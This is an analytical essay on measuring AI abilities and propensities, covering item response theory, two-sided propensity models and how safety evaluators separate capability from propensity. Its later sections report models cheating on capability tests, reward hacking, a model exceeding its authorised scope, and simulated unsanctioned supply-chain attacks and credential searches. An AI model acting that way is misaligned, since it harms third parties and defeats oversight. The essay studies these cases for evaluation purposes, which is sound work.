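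A language model may have no clear goals, so it's unclear what trying means for one. Philosophers have therefore adapted the conditional analysis to machine-learning models without making any claim about what a model wants. In the adapted version, a model counts as trying to do a task when its output is best explained as directed at that task. The model can do the task if, under some background conditions, such as a particular style of prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries in this sense.

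An evaluator can look for the pattern by changing the question. Suppose a model answers 42 when asked "What is 17 + 25?" If it is adding, it should answer 43 when 17 becomes 18, and still answer 42 when the question is reworded as "Give the sum of 17 and 25." If the prompt also tells the model to reply 42 to everything, it will still reply 42 when the question becomes 18 + 25, so its first answer was not evidence that it can add.

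A model can pass this check without succeeding at the task. For example, a model that never carries when adding would answer 32 for 17 + 25 and 33 for 18 + 25, however the evaluator phrased the question. Its outputs are directed at addition even though these answers are wrong.

The evaluator can then calculate the success rate for only the outputs directed at the task. All 1,000 of F's answers count and only 300 are correct, so F can't do the task reliably in these conditions. Only 300 of G's outputs count, but all are correct, which is evidence that G can do it. This evidence is weaker than 1,000 correct answers would be, especially if G attempted only the easiest questions. If a model never attempts the task, there is no success rate to calculate.

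In simple cases this method can show whether a system is trying, but it doesn't always give a clear answer. Suppose a model answers 41 for 17 + 25 and 42 for 18 + 25. It could be using a faulty procedure that always gives a sum one too low, or it could be adding correctly and then subtracting one. If the two explanations predict the same outputs for every question and prompt, no behavioural test can distinguish them, and researchers would have to examine the model's internal computations. The method is also hard to apply to tasks such as translation, because almost any change to the wording also changes the task.

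Program C also raises the question of how much a tester may change to get a system to try. C's moves are best explained as directed at losing, so a tester measuring its ability to win would set aside all its games. A programmer could give C the goal of winning without changing its search method, and it might then play as well as A. Whether this shows that C could win all along depends on whether its goal is part of the program or one of the conditions in which it runs.

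The same question arises for language models. If a model is defined by its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, then a new prompt leaves it unchanged, but fine-tuning produces a slightly different model. Success after fine-tuning is direct evidence only about the new model. To conclude that the original model already had the skill, an evaluator has to argue that the fine-tuning was too slight to teach it.

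### Why success is better evidence than failure

Repeated success is strong evidence of ability. Someone who guesses on twenty questions with four options each has about a one in a trillion chance of getting them all right. The system may still have memorised the answers or found a shortcut that happens to work on this test, but new and varied questions can rule out most such explanations.

A system can fail a test for many reasons besides a lack of ability, including refusal, a confusing prompt, too little time and an ineffective incentive. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say that evaluating intelligence across all possible subjects and conditions is at most "semi-computable", because the subject might always do better under some untried condition. They add that limiting the resources involved could make the search finite.

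Failure is still some evidence of inability, but its strength depends on the kind of failure. F's 700 wrong answers are better evidence of inability than G's 700 refusals, because F was attempting the questions. The evidence is also stronger when the evaluator has tried varied methods. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 50 per cent chance of having some skill, and that each elicitation method has a 60 per cent chance of revealing the skill if it exists. After one failure, the probability that the model has the skill falls to about 29 per cent. After five independent failures, it falls to about 1 per cent. But if all five methods failed for the same reason, such as a refusal that none of them could overcome, the probability is still about 29 per cent.

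A developer may want to show that a model is below a capability threshold, a level of dangerous skill that calls for extra safeguards. The model's failure on five versions of the same prompt would be weak evidence of this. The developer would need to try methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as new prompts, better tools and fine-tuning. Showing that a model is above the threshold is easier, because the model only has to succeed reliably under one set of conditions.

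## Can one mathematical model cover both abilities and tendencies?

An evaluator who is satisfied that a system is trying still has to turn its successes and failures into a measurement. Psychologists have a standard formula for doing this with abilities. In February 2026, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues extended it to propensities and proved that the formula for abilities is a special case of theirs. This might suggest that abilities and propensities are the same kind of property.

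### The logistic model of ability

The standard formula is the two-parameter logistic model (2PL), which belongs to item response theory. It gives a system's probability of success on an item as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) = 0.5, a system has an even chance of success on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. The discrimination a, which is always positive, controls how steeply the probability rises with ability.

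Suppose an item has b = 3 and a = 1. Systems with abilities of 1, 3 and 5 succeed 12, 50 and 88 per cent of the time, respectively. If a = 2, these figures become 2, 50 and 98 per cent.

In this model, more ability always means a higher probability of success. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) describes this property, monotonicity, as one of the model's assumptions, so a tester who uses the formula accepts it before seeing any results. A tester could allow a to be negative, which would make the curve fall throughout and suit an item on which less is better. But no values of a and b make the curve rise and then fall, so the formula can't describe an item on which both too little and too much of something cause failure.

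The ability scale also has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. An analyst has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average ability in the sample to zero. This is awkward with machines because they have no normative population to provide a stable average.

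### Demand scales that don't depend on the sample

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) fixes the scale with written descriptions instead. Each of its 18 rubrics describes how much a question demands of one ability or kind of knowledge, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. One of its examples is a test for children in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

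GPT-4o, a language model, then used the rubrics to grade 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. The researchers call the result ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Five people also graded a sample of the questions and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

To measure an ability, Zhou and colleagues plot a model's success rate against the demand level and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. They leave out questions that demand more of another ability than of the one being measured. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gets 62 per cent of the natural science questions right and has an ability of 4.3. If the test included 500 copies of each level-5 question, the model's average score would fall below 40 per cent, but its success rate at level 5 and its ability would stay the same.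 The curve resembles the agent characteristic curves of universal psychometrics, but uses graded demands instead of calculated difficulties.

The calculation doesn't use other models' results, so a stronger model released next month wouldn't change the 4.3. A zero on these scales means a question doesn't need the ability. A scale for caution can't work in quite the same way, because a system can be too cautious or not cautious enough.

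### Ideal points

Psychologists who measure attitudes have dealt with a similar problem. Suppose a survey asks whether people agree that immigration should stay at its present level. Someone who wants much less immigration will disagree, and so will someone who wants much more. Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, describe these people as disagreeing from opposite sides of an ideal point. They think a curve that only rises makes sense for school tests, which measure a pupil's ability in a subject, but can be too restrictive for political attitudes and consumer preferences.

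In ideal-point models, also called unfolding models, a person and a statement each have a position on a scale, and the person is most likely to agree when the two positions are close. In the version that *Unfolding-Model-Based Visualization* (2020) uses for yes-or-no answers, the probability of a yes depends only on the distance between them. Other versions allow the probability to fall faster on one side of the statement than on the other.

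Attitude surveys have no right or wrong answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues keep the hill-shaped curve but use its height to represent the probability of success at a task.

### A curve with two sides

One example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The expected values, or average payoffs over many repetitions, are $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 gamble is the best choice for someone who wants the most money on average. A reckless system will choose the 1 per cent chance of $500, while a timid one will take the certain $10.

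They measure risk aversion on a scale from −3 for extreme risk-seeking to +3 for extreme caution, with 0 as neutral. An item's demand interval is the range of a propensity within which a system is likely to succeed on it. For this item the interval is [−3, 1]. The basic formula multiplies two logistic curves:

P = σ(a(θ − b<sub>l</sub>)) · σ(a(b<sub>u</sub> − θ))

Here θ is the system's propensity, and b<sub>l</sub> and b<sub>u</sub> are the lower and upper limits of the interval. One curve rises around the lower limit and the other falls around the upper limit. Their product is high only inside the interval, where both curves are high.

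The plain product gives probabilities that are too low. With a = 1, a system at the exact centre of [−3, 1] would succeed only 78 per cent of the time, and at the centre of the narrower interval [0, 1] it would succeed only 39 per cent of the time. But a narrow interval should mean that fewer systems are suited to the item, and those that are suited should still succeed. So Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make two adjustments. If r is half the width of the interval, they replace the slope a with

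a′ = a + e<sup>1/r</sup> − 1

which makes the curve steeper for narrow intervals and leaves it almost unchanged for wide ones. They then multiply the product by

A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

which raises the peak to exactly 1. For the interval [−3, 1] with a = 1, r is 2, a′ is about 1.65 and A is about 1.08. The finished formula gives these results:

| Risk aversion (θ) | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.54 |
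| −1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.04 |

The probability at either limit is always close to one half. With a = 1, it stays between 0.50 and 0.57 however wide the interval is, so a limit has roughly the same meaning as the difficulty parameter in the 2PL model.

However, the formula puts the peak at −1 because that is the middle of the interval, which is a strange place for it. A neutral system should always pick the option with the highest expected value, but the table gives it a 90 per cent chance of doing so and gives a mildly risk-seeking system a 100 per cent chance. For an item with the interval [−3, 0], the formula gives a neutral system only about a 55 per cent chance of making the choice that is neutral by definition.

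Raising the upper limit turns the model back into the ability model. A very cautious system with θ = 3 has a 4 per cent chance when the upper limit is 1, about 52 per cent when it is 3, and over 99 per cent when it is 10. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve approaches 1 for any given θ. The interval also becomes infinitely wide, so a′ approaches a, and A approaches 1. The model then reduces to σ(a(θ − b<sub>l</sub>)), the 2PL with b<sub>l</sub> as the difficulty. If the lower limit goes to minus infinity instead, only the falling curve remains.

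To measure a system's propensity, the researchers give it many items with known intervals and look for the θ that makes its actual results most probable. This is maximum-likelihood estimation. If p<sub>i</sub>(θ) is the probability of success on item i, and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, they choose the θ that maximises

ℓ(θ) = Σ [y<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>(θ) + (1 − y<sub>i</sub>) log(1 − p<sub>i</sub>(θ))]

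In a simulation with a true propensity of −1.5, this method gave −1.51. A cruder method, which looked for the point whose surrounding intervals had the highest success rate, gave −1.09.

### Neutral demand and no demand

Each item needs two limits because a single number would not distinguish between two opposite situations. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain the width of an interval using the example of a system that has to choose whichever of two pots contains more money. If a red pot contains $100 and a blue pot contains $101, even a slight preference for red leads to failure. If the blue pot contains $200, the system can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly. A system that prefers blue succeeds in both cases.

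Suppose the example has a third pot, with $100 each in red and blue and $101 in yellow. A slight preference for red or blue leads to failure, so the interval is close to [0, 0]. This is a neutral demand, because the system has to be unbiased to succeed. If there are instead only two pots, both red, containing $100 and $101, colour preference can't affect the choice. The interval then runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, and the item makes no demand on the propensity. Both intervals have their midpoint at 0.

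Keeping the two apart is harder in practice. Under the February paper's annotation prompt, a language model tests levels from −3 to +3 and reports the last level at which a system would still succeed. An item with no demand therefore gets the interval [−3, 3]. Unless an analyst replaces these limits with −∞ and +∞, the formula predicts that a very cautious system will get such an item wrong almost half the time, even if the task is only to count the letters in "apple".

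Romero and colleagues, who released a larger set of rubrics in October 2026, do use infinities in their worked examples. But their risk rubric assigns the interval [0, 0] to a choice between a certain $100 and a 50 per cent chance of $201. A risk-seeking system would take the gamble and be right, so the interval should have no lower limit. The rubric assigns [−∞, 0] to the same choice elsewhere.

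### Measuring twelve language models

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the model on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (here, answering when one doesn't know). Each propensity has about 250 questions according to the main text, but 348 to 359 according to an appendix. The questions are multiple choice and deliberately easy, so that a wrong answer will usually reflect a bias rather than a lack of skill. In one, a researcher can apply for a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2 per cent chance of $515. GPT-4.1, which annotated the demand intervals, gave this question [−1, 3] because a strongly risk-seeking system would take the gamble.

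Ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the questions, as did OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both released in 2024. Every model answered under seven system prompts, each asking for a different level of the propensity from −3 to +3, and once with no such prompt.

Without a prompt, several models had clear biases. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 preferred red, at 1.28 and 1.11. Llama 3.2 was also extremely risk-seeking, at −2.79. When prompted to have no systematic preference about risk, it moved to +1.33, on the cautious side. The researchers also describe o1 as leaning introverted, at −0.94, but the standard error is 1.96, so o1 could easily be neutral or extraverted.

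They measure steerability by the correlation between the level requested in the prompt and the measured level. This correlation is at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, including all twelve for colour preference but only four of the twelve for extraversion.

A high correlation doesn't mean a model reached the level it was asked for. Llama 3.2 had a steerability of 0.95 for ultracrepidarianism, but its measured level only rose from −1.64 to −0.18 as the prompted level went from −3 to +3. The researchers say it may have resisted the prompts or lacked the capability to follow them.

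A low correlation doesn't always mean resistance either. GPT-4o's steerability for extraversion is 0.60, which the researchers count as resistance, but the estimate at −3 has a standard error of 1.96 and explains none of the variation in the answers. Without that estimate, the correlation is about 0.99.

Nemotron, a model from NVIDIA, had the lowest steerability of all, at 0.12 for extraversion. When prompted to be extremely introverted, it measured 2.74, which is extremely extraverted. One possible cause is that the method records only whether an answer was right. A system that fails because it is too introverted can therefore look like one that is too extraverted, unless enough items have limits on one side only. Recording which wrong option the system chose would help distinguish the two.

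The prompts may also make models look more steerable than they are. The prompt for strong risk aversion tells the model to take the safe option unless the risky one has, for example, more than twice the safe one's expected value. This is close to how the October rubric describes level +2. A model that can follow a decision rule will therefore get roughly the requested score, whether or not the prompt changes anything that deserves to be called a trait.

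### Do propensities help to predict success?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether information about propensities improves predictions. They used 360 questions, each with a passage of text. Half could be answered from the passage, and for the other half the correct response was to say that the passage didn't contain the answer. An overconfident model should do badly on the unanswerable half, and an overcautious one on the answerable half.

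They trained an assessor, a program that predicts whether a model will get a question right. The assessor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. One version received only the 18 ADeLe demand levels of each question, and another also received the question's demand interval for ultracrepidarianism.

They scored the assessors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Given one randomly chosen question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the AUROC is the probability that the assessor gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Adding ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC from 0.686 to 0.703 for models prompted to be diffident, from 0.673 to 0.689 for those with a neutral prompt, and from 0.670 to 0.689 for those prompted to be overconfident.

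These gains are small, but they came from ultracrepidarianism, the propensity that should matter most. Adding colour preference, extraversion and risk aversion brought little or no further improvement on average. One of the 18 ADeLe scales already covers recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, so the ultracrepidarianism annotations seem to add information beyond that scale.

The researchers then moved to six benchmarks that nobody had designed around a propensity, including questions from the SAT and the LSAT, two American admissions tests. They left out colour preference, and compared the assessors on twelve models:

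| Questions to predict | Average change in AUROC | p-value | Models with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From benchmarks used in training | +0.0015 | 0.38 | 8 of 12 |
| From a benchmark left out of training | +0.0190 | 0.0068 | 10 of 12 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the propensity annotations had no real effect. The annotations gave no clear gain on familiar benchmarks but a clear one on unfamiliar benchmarks. In 1,000 random pairs of a success and a failure, the better assessor would put about 19 more in the right order. The p-value is probably too low, because the test assumes the twelve models are independent, but several belong to the same family and all answered the same questions.

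Intervals also predicted better than midpoints, which supports giving items two limits. When the researchers replaced each interval with its midpoint, the AUROC on the 360 questions fell by 0.009 to 0.017, depending on the rounding and the number of propensities included. On unfamiliar benchmarks it fell by 0.007 or 0.008.

The results less clearly support the rest of the mathematical model. The assessors used the annotated demands of the questions but not the measured propensities of the language models, and a random forest doesn't use the two-sided formula. The experiment therefore shows that a question's propensity demands carry some information about which language models will fail it, but not that a language model with a measured risk aversion of 2 on one test will show the same risk aversion on another, which is what a user of the measurement would most want to know.

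### Twenty-eight propensities

The October battery from Romero and colleagues covers 28 propensities with 8,376 items. GPT-4o wrote the items, each meant to separate two neighbouring levels. For example, if an item's intended interval is [−3, 2], a system at +2 should pass it and a system at +3 should fail. GPT-5.1 then read each item and its rubric, without seeing the intended interval, and assigned its own.

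The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of the items, and both limits were within one level for 83.2 per cent. Exact agreement ranged from 62.1 per cent for cooperativeness to 6.2 per cent for psychopathy.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because the items are divided equally among only six intended intervals. Three start at −3 and end at 0, 1 or 2, and the other three are their mirror images. A rater that recognised only the direction of the bias could answer [−3, 1] for every item in one group and [−1, 3] for every item in the other. It would match a third of the items exactly and be within one level on all of them. The agreement is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.1 could identify the direction of an item's bias, but weak evidence that it could tell a mild bias from a strong one.

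Romero and colleagues say that this comparison doesn't estimate any system's propensity and that the items have no true interval to check against. Both language models worked from the same rubrics, so they could agree and both be wrong.

Each intended interval also has a limit on at most one side within the scale. Taken one at a time, these items could fit the ordinary ability model, with some of the curves reversed. A system scores in the middle of the scale because it passes both items with ordinary curves and items with reversed ones.

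### Who decides what success is?

To give an item a demand interval, someone has to decide which answer is right. The October risk rubric defines the right answer as the one with the highest expected value, so a system that chooses a certain $100 over a 50 per cent chance of $220 has made a mistake. This rule is reasonable for a company that makes thousands of small bets, but bad for someone who needs the $100 for tomorrow's rent. Her goals would give the same choice a different interval.

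The cooperativeness rubric shows the dependence on goals more clearly. In one example, a colleague asks to swap shifts, and agreeing would make the system 5 per cent slower and cost it a small bonus. The stated goal is to maximise its own efficiency and bonuses, so refusing is correct and agreeing counts as a bias towards cooperation. If the goal were to keep the whole team running smoothly, agreeing might be correct. A cooperativeness of 0 therefore means cooperating as much as the stated goal requires, which may be much less than most people would call neutral.

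Ability tests also need someone to mark the answers, but people usually disagree less about which answers are correct. Even people with very different goals will agree that 15 × 4 is 60.

Scoring by success can also hide a tendency completely. The chess programs A and B win equally often, although A plays far more gambits. If gambits do not affect the chance of winning, the games make no demand on this propensity, and no analysis of the wins can distinguish the programs.

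Romero and colleagues describe an interval as the range in which a system displays a desired behaviour, and note that the February paper assumed this behaviour to be successful performance. Their description would also let an evaluator choose "plays a gambit" or "agrees to swap" as the behaviour. That would bring the method closer to the attitude models it came from, and the evaluator would not need to decide how often a good chess program plays gambits.

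### A difference of kind or only of shape?

The proof that ability is a special case is correct, but it shows less than it seems to, because other two-sided models have the same property. Almost any curve that rises and then falls looks like a rising curve if the fall is far enough away. In the yes-or-no version of Lei and Rodriguez's model, for example, moving one side of the curve off to infinity also leaves a standard item response model.

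Distance can also matter on tests of ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places language models and benchmark questions in a shared space and uses the distances between them, together with overall performance and difficulty, to predict correct answers. Different questions suit different models, even though the outcome is whether an answer is correct. So a formula that uses positions and distances doesn't have to describe a tendency.

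There is still a good reason why abilities usually have no upper limit. Someone who can lift 50 kilograms can also lift 10, and a strong chess program can play a weak move when the task calls for one. Extra ability adds options without taking any away. A tendency determines which option the system usually takes, so a system that is extremely cautious isn't also moderately cautious. (A model that moves to any level on request has something more like an ability, which is why steerability and the unprompted level need separate measurements.)

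The zero points also differ. Zero on an ADeLe scale means that a question needs none of the ability, while zero on the risk scale means a balance between two opposite biases. The shared formula uses the same θ for both scales.

The formula also includes only one θ at a time. A small model might choose the wrong gamble because it tends to take risks or because it can't multiply 75.2 per cent by $515, but either failure counts as evidence of that tendency. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues avoided most of this problem by writing easy questions. For harder questions they relied on the random forest, which predicts failures without separating their causes. One formula can describe abilities and tendencies in turn, but it doesn't show how much each contributed to a particular failure.

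Abilities and tendencies can't differ only in the shape of their curves, because some tendencies have one-sided curves too. If every test counts fraud as a failure, less of a tendency to commit fraud is always better, and the curve only falls. If the scale is then reversed and renamed "restraint", the curve has exactly the form of the ability model. Restraint still isn't an ability, because a system with none doesn't lack a skill, and a system with a lot of it may be perfectly able to commit fraud.

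The formula is the same for both kinds of test, but b has a different meaning in each. On an ability test, b is how much skill or knowledge an item demands, while on a test of restraint it is how strong a temptation the system has to resist. An evaluator therefore has to examine the items to find out whether the test measures ability or restraint.

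## Is the capability–propensity distinction in safety evaluation the same one?

In safety evaluation, a capability is quite close to a cognitive ability, but a propensity may have little in common with a personality trait. Psychologists and safety evaluators both ask what a person or model can do and what they tend to do. Psychologists more often want to explain and predict how people behave. Safety evaluators often have to advise on whether a company should release a model, so they usually report the most it can do and how often it does something harmful.

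### From alignment to propensity

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, wanted evaluators to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it has "the propensity to harmfully apply its capabilities". They called tests of this propensity "alignment evaluations". Their examples of extreme risks included tens of thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

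The nine dangerous capabilities they listed include hacking, deceiving people and helping to build weapons. For alignment, they suggested checking whether a model pursues long-term goals that its developer or user never gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down or colludes with other AI systems against people. They also wanted evaluators to check whether it resists malicious users who want its dangerous capabilities. They left out harm from incompetence, such as bad medical advice, because they thought existing tests were better suited to it.

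Some evaluators came to prefer "propensity" to "alignment". In *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Riché and colleagues point out that an alignment evaluation could assess a model's actions or its values. They define propensities as "relative priorities between different kinds of behaviors (not motivations)". By this definition, two models that always refuse to help build a bomb have the same propensity in that situation, even if they refuse for different reasons.

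Grey and Segerie add another property, control, which is whether safeguards still work when a model tries to get around them. Evaluators of control should try to bring out a model's greatest capabilities and its worst propensities together.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code for developers, treats both capabilities and propensities as possible sources of risk. It describes propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". Its list of capabilities includes deception, and its list of propensities includes the tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, for example to deceive.

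"Lack of performance reliability", one of the ten propensities on the Commission's list, fits the Commission's own description of propensities less well. A model that gets the same sum right one time and wrong the next has no inclination towards wrong answers. A psychologist would probably treat this inconsistency as part of its arithmetic ability.

The terms still blur in recent work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts strategic deception and reward hacking as capabilities. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. Finding the flaw takes skill, but a model that exploits it without being asked has also shown a tendency.

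### Capabilities and abilities

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a capability in the psychometric sense as "a latent, monotonic property of a system" that explains and predicts success across tasks. Safety evaluators instead want an upper bound on what a system can do.

Suppose a model completes a difficult hacking task in 5 per cent of runs. In the logistic model of ability with a = 1, its ability is about 2.9 units below the task's difficulty, so a psychologist would conclude that the task is well beyond it. A safety evaluator would be more worried, because someone who ran the model 50 times would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success if the runs were independent. Evaluators sometimes imitate these repeated attempts with best-of-N sampling, generating many answers and keeping the best.

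The psychologist and the safety evaluator could agree completely about the model's ability and still report different things. Grey and Segerie also apply the upper bound only to *dangerous* capabilities. In other capability tests, evaluators often use about as much elicitation as ordinary users would. So the upper bound seems to come from the purpose of the test, and capability and ability could well be the same property.

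In practice, an upper bound on capability is only the best result so far. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that letting AI agents use more computing power changed their measured capability. A result obtained with a tight limit on computing power could therefore be well below what a determined attacker would get.

Tendencies can also spoil a capability test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Grey and Segerie describe a similar case in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, where an agent based on OpenAI's o1 cheated instead of solving the task. That run showed that the agent would cheat, but not whether it could have solved the task.

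### Propensities and traits

The match is worse for propensity. Safety evaluators usually report a propensity as a proportion, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that this proportion depends heavily on the mix of situations tested, just as a raw test score depends on the mix of easy and hard questions.

Ability testers can adjust for the mix of questions by estimating each question's difficulty, but according to Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, most propensity tests have no comparable scale for how strongly a situation encourages the behaviour. They also object that many tests ask models what they would do in an imaginary situation with no real consequences.

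A trait such as caution can be too high or too low, whereas most of the propensities that worry safety evaluators are bad at only one extreme. They would not object to a model that never seeks power, for example. The psychometric approach can even count the safer behaviour as a failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues mention a system that communicates well but is less likely to succeed at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. Their two-sided model would attribute such a failure to too little of a propensity, but a safety evaluator would probably welcome the low tendency to manipulate.

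There are exceptions. Shevlane and colleagues want a model that doesn't resist being shut down but does resist malicious users. A model that gives in to everyone would fail the second requirement, and one that gives in to nobody would fail the first. Refusal is similar, since too little makes a model dangerous and too much makes it useless. An evaluator could use the two-sided model for these propensities.

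A rate can also change because a capability changes. Grey and Segerie give the example of truthfulness, which requires both knowing the truth and reporting it honestly. Suppose a model knows the answer to half of all questions and reports what it knows 90 per cent of the time, so 45 per cent of its answers are truthful. If its successor knows the answer to 80 per cent of the questions and is just as honest, 72 per cent of its answers are truthful. A developer could mistakenly report this increase as progress on honesty, although only the model's knowledge has improved.

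Harmlessness is a harder case, because no one can predict which way a model's capability will bias the measurement. Riché and colleagues argue that a more capable model with the same good intentions might do more harm, because its harmful actions are more effective, or might appear less harmful, because it is better at deception. They recommend separating propensities that depend heavily on capability from those that don't, especially when comparing small models with large ones.

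They also note that a capability test could count as a special case of a propensity test, with success and failure as the two kinds of behaviour, though the success rate measures capability well only if the system is trying to succeed.

### Measuring in order to decide

Safety evaluators advise on decisions, so they don't always need to measure a model's propensities. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". A psychologist who assumed the worst about everyone's honesty would have no reason to test it. But it makes sense for a developer to assume the worst about a model if a wrong guess could kill thousands of people.

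But the assumption applies only at the start. They say that to release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance from alignment evaluations that the model will behave as intended. Alternatively, developers could remove the dangerous capability or block access to it. Riché and colleagues acknowledge that propensity evaluations would be less useful if regulators preferred this approach.

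The Commission's chapter also gives capabilities priority. It covers only risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, so a weak model with unpleasant tendencies falls outside it. The chapter includes a test for whether a new model is at least as safe as an older one the developer has already assessed. The new model's scores on capability benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, within a negligible margin. For propensities, there must be no *known* difference that could be expected to increase the risk materially. The developer therefore has to produce numbers for capabilities but can rely much more on judgement for propensities, probably because capability tests are much better developed.

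The chapter's rules on elicitation go beyond typical behaviour, which is what a psychologist would normally measure for a trait such as extraversion. Developers must elicit both capabilities and propensities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and their elicitation must also match how they expect people to use the model. They therefore have a reason to look at the worst behaviour someone could bring out as well as the usual behaviour.

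### Two release decisions

OpenAI's decisions about two models in 2026 show how a company can act on either a model's capability or its propensity. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, one of the capability thresholds in its safety rules. It based this on what Astra did in tests, which included defeating the protections of a hardened operating system.

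The security company Irregular was slightly more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This need not conflict with OpenAI's result, since the targets may have been different. Success is also better evidence of a model's abilities than failure is, so OpenAI had good reason to rely on what it had seen Astra do.

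OpenAI still released Astra, but with restrictions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of sessions in which it uses tools, and controls to detect unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI said its safeguards had to address both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. According to its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. Refusing is a propensity, so OpenAI responded to a finding about capability partly by changing a propensity.

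The later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, raised a different concern. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Measuring its hacking skill better would not have resolved that concern. Skill still mattered to the decision, because a less capable model that exceeds its instructions can do much less damage.

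A capability threshold works well when a developer can describe in advance what a model would have to do to cross it. A few clear successes are then enough to show that the model has crossed it. A threshold for a propensity is harder to set, because the developer would have to choose a rate, such as one unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks, and say which tasks count. Riché and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers of dangerous models might one day have to show that a propensity was below such a threshold.

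### More inclined or more skilled?

AISI used simulations to test Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI found that Astra engaged in supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such an attack, an attacker tampers with software to reach the people who rely on it. According to the news site The Next Web, a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) switched off, completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the task.

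The rate is about 4.6 times higher, and the natural reading is that Astra is much more inclined to attack things it shouldn't. But a model has to attempt an attack and also succeed, so the figures combine inclination with skill. (If AISI also counted unfinished attacks, the figures would be closer to attempt rates.)

Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, so it must have attempted one in at least that many. Skill alone could explain the difference only if Sol attempted attacks just as often and succeeded in at most about 22 per cent of its attempts, which is a fairly strict condition.

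Irregular's results make such a low success rate look unlikely at first. Sol averaged 94 per cent on individual tasks simulating network attacks and 85 per cent at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while Astra averaged 100 per cent on both. At evading detection, Sol scored 51 per cent and Astra 52 per cent.

Small differences can add up over a long task, however. If Sol had an 85 per cent chance of succeeding at each step of a ten-step attack, it would complete the whole attack only about 20 per cent of the time, while a model that never failed a step would always complete it. This calculation is hypothetical, because the steps in AISI's simulation might be easier or harder than Irregular's tasks, but it shows that a difference in skill could still explain the result.

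OpenAI's own evidence seems to count against greater inclination. In the system card, its safety document for the model, OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI ran both models on internal coding tasks in simulation and counted flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (2026) reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol over 54,218 tasks. If the flags were independent, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

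Even in those tasks, Astra did worse on one measure, with more flags for searching for credentials such as passwords. The coding tasks also differed from the situations in AISI's simulation. A model could behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work but worse when an attack would help it finish a task.

Which model does better overall depends on how common each situation is. If OpenAI had added tasks like AISI's to its own set and counted each completed attack as one flag, Astra would have had more flags than Sol once those tasks made up more than about 1 in 320. A successful attack may be far more serious than a typical flag, and then even rarer attacks would outweigh the difference in ordinary tasks.

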